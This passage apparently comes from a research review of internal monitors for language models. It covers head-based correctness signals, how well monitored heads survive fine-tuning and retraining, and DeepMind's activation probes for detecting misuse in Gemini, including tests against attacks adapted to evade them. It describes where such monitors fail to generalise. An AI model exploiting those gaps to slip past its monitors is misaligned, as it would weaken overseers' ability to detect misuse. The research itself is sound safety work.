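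The tests used five models and five datasets covering general knowledge, medicine, mathematics and claim checking. Averaged over all heads, the spread had an AUROC of 0.736. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.655.

A classifier that learned a separate weight for each head scored 0.867 on the kind of data it was trained on. On other datasets its score fell by 0.131, which left it no better than a plain average over all heads. Knowing which heads mattered in one domain therefore gave no advantage in another. This is discouraging for a monitor that relies on a few chosen heads, although the plain average held up reasonably well.

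There is less evidence on further training. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable check for induction heads, scoring each head's induction pattern on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and applying the same selection rule before and after fine-tuning. This can show whether a head keeps its attention pattern, but a monitor is reliable only if the pattern also keeps its relation to the model's behaviour. During the original training of OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani found that the components that mattered varied more from prompt to prompt after the first 32 billion tokens. Neither Basu and colleagues nor Ostmeier and colleagues report testing their tools before and after fine-tuning the same model.

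For a newly trained model, an operator would have to find the head again, as Basu and colleagues did in each of their models. Bali and colleagues found that, in the deeper layers, heads that varied more between training runs tended to be more important than others in the same layer, so the heads most worth monitoring may be the hardest to find again. Even if grouped-query models have more concentrated circuits, as some claim, nobody has shown that those circuits persist across versions.

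### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind uses a different kind of internal monitor, the activation probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The research in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed the probes that now help detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Using a probe does not require explaining how the model produces a behaviour or claiming that one head is responsible for it.

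Probes still have to work on new inputs. In tests on requests related to cyberattacks, existing designs had trouble generalising from short prompts to long ones, so the researchers developed new designs. They also tested the probes on multi-turn conversations and on attacks adapted to evade them. Combining probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for little compute, so even this system does not rely on internal activity alone.
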